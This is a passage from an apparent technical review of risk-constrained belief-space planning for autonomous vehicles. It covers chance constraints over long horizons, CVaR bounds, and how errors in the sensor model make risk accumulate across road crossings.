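They also criticise chance constraints for becoming harder to satisfy as the planning horizon grows. For collision risk, this seems to be a strength. If each of 50 beliefs has a 99.9 per cent chance of being safe, the plan passes an inner limit of 99.9 per cent, but if the risks are independent, it has a 4.9 per cent chance of a collision. A longer plan with the same risk at each belief would also pass, even though its total risk would be higher. The two-level constraint prevents the agent from accepting a single very dangerous belief, but a separate limit on total risk is needed to stop small risks from accumulating.

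The outer level also depends on how many futures the planner samples. If 100 sampled futures all pass, up to 3 per cent of all futures could still fail, at 95 per cent confidence.

*Anytime Probabilistically Constrained Provably Convergent Online Belief Space Planning* (2024) addresses planning that must produce an action whenever time runs out, and describes existing constrained methods as unreliable in this setting. *Accelerated Online Risk-Averse Policy Evaluation in POMDPs with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) aims to speed up risk-averse planning. It uses a simplified model to calculate upper and lower bounds on CVaR, then discards any action the bounds show to be worse than another. In tests on several problems, the bounds separated safe policies from dangerous ones and made planning considerably faster. Bounds on CVaR do not by themselves limit the probability of a collision.

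### When the belief is wrong

All these methods calculate risk from a belief and a prediction of what will happen next. Their guarantees hold only under the following assumptions:

| Method | Belief | Movement of vehicles and people | Sensors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk budget | gives correct step risks | follows known probabilities, which the designer has checked separately | have known noise |
| Execution risk | is exact and conditioned on survival | follows known probabilities | have known error rates |
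| ConstrainedZero | is accurate, and its mean and spread contain enough information | matches the simulator | match the simulator |
| Conformal shield | is accurate about the robot's own position | can follow any pattern, because the radius adapts to past errors | show every pedestrian's position |
| Two-level constraint | is correct after every observation | follows known probabilities | have known error rates |

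The same mistake in a sensor model affects every crossing, so its effects build up instead of cancelling out. With the misjudged engine sensor, for example, the agent calculates a risk of 0.5 per cent per crossing, but the true risk is 1.24 per cent. Over 100 independent crossings, it calculates a 39 per cent chance of a collision when the true figure is 71 per cent. With a risk budget of 1 per cent, its calculations allow two crossings, but even one exceeds the budget.

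Planning for the highest plausible miss rate would prevent this unless the filter has dropped the state that includes the hidden car. In that case, the agent calculates a risk of zero at every crossing and never uses up its risk budget.
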